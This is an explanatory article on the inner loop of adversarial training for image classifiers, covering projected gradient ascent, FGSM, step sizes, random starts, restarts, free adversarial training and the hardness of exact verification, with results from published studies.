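# Gradient ascent, random restarts and pruning in the inner loop of adversarial training: how they work and where they fail

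## The worst-case problem that adversarial training has to solve

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training fits the model to each input as it stands, while adversarial training first searches for a small change that makes the model do badly on that input and then fits the model to the changed version. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, where a change means slightly altering pixel values.

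An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, put it in a different class.

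The damage comes from the direction of each shift. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is large when there are many thousands of pixels. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, allowing shifts of 0.25. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

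### What the attacker may do

Before anyone can ask for the worst change, somebody has to fix which changes count. Write the input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the change as δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), so that the model receives x + δ. The perturbation set S contains every δ that the attacker may use. Two choices are common:

- The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. Each pixel may move by at most ε, and all of them may move at once.
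- The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every δ with δ₁² + … + δₙ² ≤ ε². It limits the straight-line length of the change, so the attacker can spend the allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

The same ε allows changes of very different sizes in the two cases. A picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by ε produces a total change of length ε√3072, or about 55ε. In both cases, a careful definition also keeps every pixel within its permitted range so that the result is still a valid picture.

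Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use ℓ∞ balls with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8 (on a 0 to 255 scale) on CIFAR-10. They treat the ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and call for better measures of similarity. The ball is a rough stand-in because a slight rotation of a photograph looks harmless but can change many pixels by far more than ε.

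The definition also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to each pixel. An attacker without the weights can run the search on another network and hope the results carry over. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, a seven-step white-box search left 50.0% of the test images correctly classified. When the same search was run on an independently trained copy, the original network classified 64.2% of the resulting images correctly, and when it was run on a copy without adversarial training, 86.0%. The search inside adversarial training is white-box, since whoever trains the model has the weights.

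### The objective

Mądry and colleagues put the whole task in one line:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label of x, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. "Max over δ ∈ S" is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause for this input and these weights. E averages that loss over inputs and labels from the data distribution D; in practice, one averages over the training set. "Min over θ" means choosing the weights that make this average as low as possible.

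The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after the weights are set and chooses again whenever they change. A program implements this as two nested loops. The inner loop searches for δ with the weights fixed, and the outer loop updates the weights on the perturbed inputs that the inner loop returns. If the inner maximum were small for every input, no allowed change could cause an error. This guarantee makes the formula attractive, but it holds only for the true maximum.

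The formula also uses a surrogate loss, L, in place of the number of errors, which is what people care about. The error on a single example is either 0 or 1 and stays constant almost everywhere as δ changes, so a search has no slope to follow. L is a smoother function, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy does not rank changes exactly as the error count would. For example, if one change leaves the correct class with probability 0.4 and a single rival with 0.6, the model is wrong and the loss is 0.92. If another change leaves the correct class with 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 evenly among nine rivals, the loss rises to 1.20 even though the model is right. A search that maximises cross-entropy would select the second change. A logit margin avoids this particular problem. It is the highest raw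 score (logit) among the rival classes minus the correct class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong.

### Why the inner maximum is out of reach

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for logistic regression over the ℓ∞ ball, the worst-case perturbation shifts each input coordinate by ε, either with or against the sign of its weight depending on the label. At ε = 0.25, this perturbation raised the error of their classifier for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

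Deep networks offer no such formula, because their loss is not concave in the input. A concave function has one hill, and walking uphill leads to the top. Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z), and these put bends in the landscape. Two of them are enough to cause trouble. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1 and let the loss be

> max(0, −δ) + 2 · max(0, δ − 0.2)

This has a peak of height 1 at δ = −1 and another of height 1.6 at δ = 1, and it is flat between 0 and 0.2. A search that starts at −0.3 climbs to the lower peak and stops there. A search that starts at 0.1 has no slope to follow. A real network has thousands of inputs and ReLUs.

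Brute force can determine exactly whether an adversarial example exists. Each ReLU is either active (z positive, passed through) or inactive (output 0), and once all of these states are fixed, the network is linear and the question is easy. But k ReLUs allow up to 2^k combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Finding an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball has this form because the ball limits the input, and "this rival outscores the correct class" limits the output.

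The proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or C", and the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can handle a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C)) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs equals the number of clauses only if the input solves the puzzle. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs to lie close to 0 or 1. A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and nobody knows how to do that.

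The problem stays NP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that no allowed change does harm, is co-NP-complete for several definitions of robustness.

NP-completeness reflects the hardest networks anyone could construct, and some ordinary networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, then verified one with more than 100,000, using a solver for problems that mix continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices. The solving time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many can switch state inside the ball. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of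 identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. In the one trained to optimise a provable bound, about 121 ReLUs per image could switch, and the solver took 3.5 seconds on average. In the adversarially trained one, about 546 could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds. At that rate, a single pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 94 days on their eight-processor machine, and training needs many passes.

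Solvers and hardware have improved since, but the limits remain. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. The competition's networks for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the time limit averages about 100 seconds per question. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with eighteen questions and an average time limit of twenty minutes each. Checks this long can be practical for a finished model, but they are not feasible at every step of training.

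### Lower bounds and upper bounds

So practitioners search, and keep the worst change they find. Call it δ̂. It is one member of S, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over S:

> L(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Any search returns a lower bound on the worst loss. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Anyone can confirm an error that the attack finds by running the model on the perturbed input, but an error that the attack misses counts as a correct classification. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the true worst case, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. In the small example above, if the model errs wherever the loss exceeds 1.2, a search that stops on the lower peak will wrongly record the input as robust.

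The results of Mądry and colleagues show this effect. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε. Their main attack was projected gradient ascent, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated uphill steps and returns to the perturbation set after each. It reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

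How far the last figure lies above the truth is usually unknown. Tjeng and colleagues could find out, because their networks were small enough for an exact answer. They ran PGD and their solver on MNIST classifiers of one design, each trained for a different ε:

| ε | Errors PGD found | True errors (exact solver) | Earlier provable upper limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
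| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD missed a fifth of the vulnerable images, so robust accuracy measured with PGD would have been about 61% when the true figure was 51%. The missed images were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit ε. The last column comes from methods that err in the opposite direction, because they prove some images safe and leave the rest undecided. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between their figure and PGD's. The table does not give a general error rate for PGD, since these networks were trained to optimise a provable bound. The one adversarially trained network for which Tjeng and colleagues obtained an exact answer had a different design and was tested only at ε = 0.1, where PGD found errors on 9.03% of images and the solver on 9.74%. But the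 gap clearly varies between models, so a weak search can rank two models in the wrong order.

Inflated accuracy can sometimes be spotted without running a solver. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only against FGSM. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can reach 70% accuracy against that attacker.

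### One search, two uses

Training and evaluation run the same kind of search for different reasons. In training it supplies examples, and since it runs on every batch it has to be cheap. A single training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and pick a random starting δ in S for each input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move δ a step uphill, and bring it back into S if it has left. Repeat a set number of times; Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.
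4. Stop, and treat the perturbed inputs as ordinary data with their original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on those inputs, and update the weights. (Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is a sound direction for the full min-max problem.)
6. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

Each pass through step 3 takes roughly as much compute as an ordinary training step, so seven passes increase the compute for training about eightfold. The result is still an approximation, and minimising it does not necessarily reduce the true worst-case loss. As Tjeng and colleagues note, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on that loss, whereas certified training, its main rival, minimises an upper bound.

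The search used in evaluation has to be strong because its results serve as evidence of the model's robustness. It can use far more computation per image than in training, since the weights no longer change and the test set is finite. For their hardest MNIST test, Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, a total of 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 in training. Accuracy fell to 89.3%, from 93.2% with the training-sized search.

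Random starts are standard in training, but training mostly doesn't use restarts, which repeat the whole search on the same input with the same weights and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues left restarts out because training passes over the data many times and each input gets a new random start on each pass. Restarts are used mainly in evaluation, as is pruning, which here means ending part of a search early to save computation. Pruning also appears in methods for reducing the computation that training needs.

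## How projected gradient ascent finds a perturbation

PGD alternates between moving uphill and projecting back onto the perturbation set. The projection is simple geometry, but the uphill move needs some care because the steepest direction depends on how we measure the length of a step.

### The step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at the current point, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i increases. For a small move d, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

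> L(θ, x + δ + d, y) ≈ L(θ, x + δ, y) + g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ

The best small move makes the sum on the right as large as possible while staying within some length α, the step size.

Suppose first that α is an ℓ∞ limit, so |dᵢ| ≤ α for every i. Each term of the sum can then be maximized separately, by setting dᵢ = α when gᵢ is positive and dᵢ = −α when it is negative. This gives d = α · sign(g), which raises the estimated loss by α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

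With an ℓ2 limit, the move d can point in any direction, but its straight-line length is at most α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most α‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of g, and it reaches that value only when d points in the same direction as g. The best move is therefore d = α · g/‖g‖₂, the normalised gradient multiplied by α.

Both formulas discard the size of the gradient. This helps because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as a model grows confident. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class, so at p = 0.999 it is only −0.001. A search that moved by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would barely leave its starting point on such an image. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set. It is less clear why sign steps also find better adversarial examples than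 raw gradients. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) call this a puzzle and guess that the strong fluctuations of sign steps help the search escape poor solutions.

FGSM is the special case of projected gradient ascent that takes one step of size α = ε from the clean image. It would find the worst-case perturbation exactly if the loss were linear in the input across the whole ball.

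### The projection and the full procedure

Projection replaces δ with the nearest point in the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, it clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε], so values above ε become ε and values below −ε become −ε. For the ℓ2 ball, it leaves δ unchanged if ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

A second clip keeps every pixel of x + δ in its valid range, here 0 to 1. Since the clean pixel already lies in that range, this clip can only pull δᵢ towards 0, and δ stays inside the ball. (In the ℓ2 case the two operations together may miss the nearest permitted point slightly, but they always return a permitted one.)

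One batch of ℓ∞ training looks like this:

```
delta = random values between -eps and eps, one per pixel
delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x

repeat K times:
    loss  = sum of cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
    g     = gradient of loss with respect to delta
    delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
    delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x

loss    = mean of cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
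g_w     = gradient of loss with respect to weights
weights = optimiser_step(weights, g_w)
```

For ℓ2, the random start comes from the ℓ2 ball and two lines of the loop change. The step becomes `delta + alpha * g / norm(g)` and the first clip becomes `delta * min(1, eps / norm(delta))`, with a separate norm for each image. The last three lines treat delta as a constant, so the program does not differentiate through the search that produced it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the usual practice.

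### An example by hand

Take a model with two inputs and the score

> f = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8

It classifies an input as positive when f is above 0. At the input (0.5, 0.5), f is 0.2, and the correct label is positive. Let ε = 0.1. With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)), raising the loss means lowering f, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1), which means decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂.

The ℓ∞ worst case is δ = (−0.1, 0.1). It lowers the score by 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, to −0.2, so the model is wrong. The ℓ2 worst case changes each input in proportion to its weight, giving δ ≈ (−0.095, 0.032). It lowers the score by 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.316, to about −0.116. The model is still wrong, but by less, because the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.

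Starting at the clean input to keep the arithmetic simple, three ℓ∞ steps of size 0.04 go as follows:

| Step | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08) | −0.12 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.20 |

Without the clip, the third step would have reached a score of −0.28 with a change that the attacker is not allowed to make. A single FGSM step of 0.1 reaches the same final point, so the extra steps don't improve the attack on this model.

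They start to pay once the function bends. Add one ReLU to the score:

> f = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8 + 10 · max(0, 0.44 − x₁)

Near the clean input, the score function and its gradient are the same as before. But once x₁ falls below 0.44, decreasing it further raises the score. FGSM jumps past that threshold to (0.4, 0.6), where the score is 0.2, the same as at the start. The worst allowed point is (0.44, 0.6), with a score of −0.08, but FGSM misses it, so the model appears robust on this input.

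Steps of 0.04 also overshoot, but by less, and the search recovers. The first step gives a score of 0.04. The second takes x₁ to 0.42, past the fold, and the score rises to 0.08. The gradient for x₁ has changed sign there, so the third step moves x₁ back to 0.46, while x₂ reaches its limit of 0.6. The score is now −0.02, so the search has found an adversarial example.

A fourth step would lose it again. The search would return to x₁ = 0.42, where the score is 0.06, and then alternate between the two points. A program that keeps the last point, like the one above, gets a different result from one that keeps the best point. Smaller steps reduce the problem. With α = 0.01, the score stays at about −0.01 or lower once x₂ has reached its limit and x₁ has reached the fold. Some attacks shrink the step as they run. Auto-PGD, for example, starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls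 (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026).

Theory supports shrinking steps in at least one simple setting. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, studied a wide two-layer network with random weights, a squared loss and a small ℓ2 ball. They proved that projected gradient ascent with a small fixed step very probably gets close to a local maximum on the surface of the ball in a polynomial number of iterations, and that it converges to that maximum if the step then shrinks at a suitable rate. Their network is untrained and has smooth units instead of ReLUs, so the result describes the start of training at best. The local maximum may also be well below the highest one.

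### Step size and number of steps

K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα. Kα must therefore be at least ε to reach the edge of the ℓ∞ ball from the clean value, and at least 2ε to get from one edge to the other. Training normally begins at a random point, which may lie on the wrong side, so the second bound matters. Seven steps of ε/4 move a pixel by at most 1.75ε, so about one coordinate in eight starts too far away to reach the correct edge, even if every gradient sign stays constant (ignoring the limits on valid pixel values). Ten steps of ε/4 allow 2.5ε, which leaves a little over for corrections.

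*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows how steps that are too small weaken PGD. On tabular cybersecurity data, ten-step PGD had been a weaker attack than FGSM, the method it refines. The researchers reran the ten steps with sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. The attack grew stronger with every increase but didn't match FGSM until the step size reached 0.05. The simplest explanation is that small steps don't go far enough, since ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.1, a third of the way to the edge of the allowed region when ε = 0.3.

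Large steps reach the edge quickly but then jump about. Chiang and colleagues reduced this trade-off by drawing a separate step size for each pixel at each step, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so that the average is a. Against a CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues, 20 ordinary steps left 47.04% of test images correctly classified, 20 randomised steps left 45.92%, and 100 ordinary steps left 45.29%. Randomising the step size therefore lowered accuracy by about two thirds as much as taking five times as many steps. Ordinary PGD also improved when they tuned its step size, so part of the advantage came from comparing against a step size that was not the best available.

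Gowal and colleagues settled on ten steps for training. They warn that using fewer than seven without special care often produces networks whose gradients no longer lead to their adversarial examples, and they found no significant gain from more than ten. *TAET* (2025) compares five steps with ten on data whose classes differ greatly in size. Going from five to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard, fixed set of four attacks, from 19.77% to 31.17%, but lowered clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images, from 78.86% to 74.25%. The gain under AutoAttack is larger than one should expect elsewhere, because it comes from a single unusual data distribution.

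### Which loss to climb

A logit margin follows the model's errors more faithfully than cross-entropy does, so it looks like the better function for the search to climb. In training, it did worse. Gowal and colleagues trained networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with three different losses in the inner loop and cross-entropy in the outer loop each time. They then attacked each network twice, once with 40 PGD steps on the margin and once with a much stronger combination that included AutoAttack:

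| Loss in the inner loop | Clean accuracy | Under 40 PGD steps | Under the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Distance from the clean prediction | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Logit margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |

The network trained with the margin loss was more accurate than the cross-entropy one under the weaker attack, but two points less accurate under the stronger one. Ten repeated runs of the cross-entropy version varied by only about 0.23 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as a mild form of gradient masking, in which training makes the search less effective without removing the adversarial examples. The pattern was stronger with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, where the margin-trained network's accuracy fell from 61.53% under the weaker attack to 55.18% under the stronger one.

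The middle row uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction on the perturbed image has moved from the prediction on the clean one. This choice comes from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds the divergence to the ordinary loss on clean images. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so the gradient there is also zero and a search that starts at the clean image never moves.

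### Batch normalisation and the choice of norm

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using a mean and a variance. In training mode, a layer computes both from the current batch and updates their stored running averages. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages without changing them. The inner loop can run in either mode, and well-known implementations differ in which they use.

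In training mode, each image's gradient depends on the other images in the batch, and the running averages that the finished network will use include statistics from every intermediate perturbation. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared training and evaluation modes on six network designs and recommends evaluation mode. It raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all six, while accuracy under AutoAttack changed by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

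Settings outside the inner loop can matter far more than those inside it. On one of these designs, changing only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Comparing two inner loops is therefore of little use unless the rest of the training is the same.

The choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is part of defining the attacker rather than a matter of tuning, but it affects ε and the step size. For ℓ∞, Gowal and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. For ℓ2, they used ε = 128/255 and ten steps of 15/255. The ℓ2 limit allows less change overall even though its ε is larger, because moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

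### What the search costs

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with K steps therefore takes K + 1 of each per batch, which is 2 for a single-step method, 8 for seven steps, 11 for ten and 41 for forty. Standard training needs only one of each, so seven-step training takes eight times as much computation.

Measured times roughly agree. *TAET* reports 54 seconds per epoch (one pass over the training data) with five steps, 85 with ten, 208 with thirty and 270 with forty. The time grows almost exactly linearly, at about 6.2 seconds per step plus 23 seconds for everything else. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step training, which is 6.9 times as long. The ratio may be below 8 because the inner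 passes can skip the gradients for the weights.

### The recipe of 2017 and current practice

The settings that made the method standard came from Mądry and colleagues: 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, where ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where ε = 8/255. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell as the search that tested it could travel farther:

| Search | Farthest a pixel can travel | Accuracy |
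|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step of 8/255 | 8/255 | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps of 2/255 | 14/255 | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 | 40/255 | 45.8% |

The last two rows show accuracy for the same weights. Running the search for 20 steps instead of seven lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points, so the seven-step search had missed adversarial examples it could in principle have reached. The seven-step search also generated the training examples, so those very probably fell short of the worst case too.

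Taking more than twenty steps brings diminishing returns. Shafahi and colleagues measured the released CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 45.84% under 20 steps and 45.29% under 100. This plateau is not necessarily the true robust accuracy, because one search can stall where others succeed. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison network with standard ten-step PGD, and its accuracy was 53.41% under 20 PGD steps and 49.12% under AutoAttack. The part of AutoAttack that performs gradient ascent on cross-entropy, as PGD does, accounted for less than one percentage point of that drop.

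Ten steps of size ε/4 have become the usual training setting, which for ε = 8/255 means steps of 2/255. Ye and colleagues use it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and so do *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) and *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026). All four defence methods on which *SDM* (2026) tests its new attack also trained with these values. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) keeps the step size at ε/4 when it lowers ε to 4/255 and 2/255.

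Most departures from the rule are small. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses seven steps of ε/5, which cover only 1.4ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses twenty steps of ε/4 and weights clean and perturbed images equally in the loss. The departures are larger on ImageNet, where the choice still depends on the compute required. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* uses two steps there, and Ye and colleagues also use two steps on a 100-class subset with ε = 4/255.

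### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the K + 1 passes. A backward pass computes the gradient for each weight layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has computed nearly everything needed for the gradient with respect to the input. Standard adversarial training computes the two gradients in separate passes, but free adversarial training computes both in the same pass and uses them to update the weights and the perturbation.

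On its own, this would give each perturbation only one step per visit to an image. So the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of weight updates the same:

```
delta = 0
for each batch (x, y):
    repeat m times:
        loss     = mean of cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
        g_w, g_x = gradients for weights and for delta   (one pass)
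        weights  = weights - learning_rate * g_w
        delta    = clip(delta + eps * sign(g_x), -eps, eps)
```

This differs from PGD with m steps in two ways. First, the weights change between steps of δ, so each step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update. Second, the perturbation carries over from one batch to the next as the starting point for different images. Because the step size is ε, each coordinate of δ is always −ε, 0 or ε, which makes the search much coarser than one with steps of ε/4.

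On CIFAR-10 the results matched seven-step training at about a seventh of the time:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20 PGD steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, free training with m = 4 was faster than two-step PGD training (3,016 minutes versus 10,435) but gave lower accuracy under 100 PGD steps (31.8% versus 36.3%).

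Later runs by Pang and colleagues cast some doubt on the parity between free training and PGD training on CIFAR-10. Their free-trained network, with m = 4, had 45.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a PGD-trained network of the same design and weight decay had 52.19%. But the free-trained network was trained for 24 epochs and the other for 110, so the gap reflects the length of training as well as the method. Together, the two studies suggest that free training is an efficient choice when computation is limited, and that whether it matches PGD training depends on how well the PGD training is tuned.

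Methods outside image classification also carry perturbations over from one batch to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains an interpretability method against an adversary that takes three steps per batch, starting from where it stopped on the previous batch. The paper calls this shortcut efficient but "not principled", because training might trap the adversary at a poor local optimum, where its loss would be uninformative. For evaluation, the adversary therefore starts a new search on every batch and takes more steps.

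## Random starting points and restarts

If the weights are fixed and the search starts at the clean image, PGD follows the same path every time, so running it again adds nothing. Random starts and restarts both make the search random. A random start adds almost no computation because it needs no gradient. Restarts repeat the whole search, so running K steps from each of R starts takes R × K gradient computations in total.

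### Why not start at the clean image

The one-dimensional example from the first section had the loss max(0, −δ) + 2 · max(0, δ − 0.2), with δ between −1 and 1. At δ = 0, common software computes a slope of zero, so a search that starts there never moves. A start drawn uniformly from the interval has a 50% chance of landing left of 0 and climbing the lower peak, a 10% chance of landing on the flat stretch and staying there, and a 40% chance of landing right of 0.2 and climbing the higher peak. One random start therefore finds the worst case 40% of the time, and five starts find it 92% of the time.

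Trained networks have flat stretches too. Mądry and colleagues found that their adversarially trained MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three rescales the image and sets everything below a threshold to zero. If a pixel has the value 0.1 and the lowest threshold is 0.3, the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero, and a sign step doesn't change it. With ε = 0.3, a random start lifts the pixel above the threshold with probability 1/6, and gradient ascent then has a slope to follow. Each random start raises a different set of dark pixels above the threshold.

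Some inner losses, such as the TRADES divergence, have zero gradient at the clean image, so gradient ascent cannot start there. Starting every search at the clean image can also let the network lower its training loss by having misleading gradients at that point. This is one reason researchers have tried random starts as a remedy for the sudden collapse of single-step training.

A random start is not always an improvement, though. Mądry and colleagues ran FGSM on four CIFAR-10 networks, once from the clean image and once after a small random move:

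| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM after a random move |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 32.7% | 25.1% |
| Small, PGD training | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| Wide, PGD training | 56.1% | 60.3% |

The random move strengthened the attack on the ordinary networks and weakened it on the PGD-trained ones. The loss of a PGD-trained network is probably closer to linear near the image, so the gradient at the clean image already gives a good direction and the random move only uses up part of the allowed perturbation. Unlike a search with many steps, a single-step search has no chance to recover from a bad start.

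### Many peaks of similar height

The benefit of restarts depends on how much the local maxima differ. Mądry and colleagues studied this on five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, using both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. They drew 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image, ran PGD from each point until the loss stopped rising, and recorded the final loss.

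The searches clearly ended in different places. The distances between their end points were close to the distance expected between two random points of the ball, about 45ε for a CIFAR-10 image, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss fell and then rose again, but even in the middle it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

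However, the final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and were much lower for the adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD solves the inner problem well enough in practice. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, but accepted that isolated higher ones might exist.

This evidence is very strong for the tested images but weak for all others. If 100,000 independent starts on an image never reach an unusually high maximum, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts on that image would reach one. But the sample has only five images per dataset. Even if 45% of all images had such a maximum, a random sample of five would include none of them about 5% of the time.

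Local maxima with similar losses can also differ in whether they fool the model. If only two classes matter for an image, the model is wrong when the cross-entropy exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. When the losses at that image's local maxima range from 0.66 to 0.72, some of the maxima are adversarial examples and others are not, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the starting point.

### How many starts it takes

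Let p be the share of starting points from which the search reaches an adversarial example, for one image and one set of weights. The starts are independent draws, so R of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^R, and at least one succeeds with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)^R

| p | Success with 20 starts | Success with 100 starts | Starts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 29 |
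| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 149 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2,995 |

If each random start has probability p of finding an adversarial example, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3/p starts. Twenty starts, a common number in evaluations, are enough for an image with p = 0.2 but will probably fail on one with p = 0.02.

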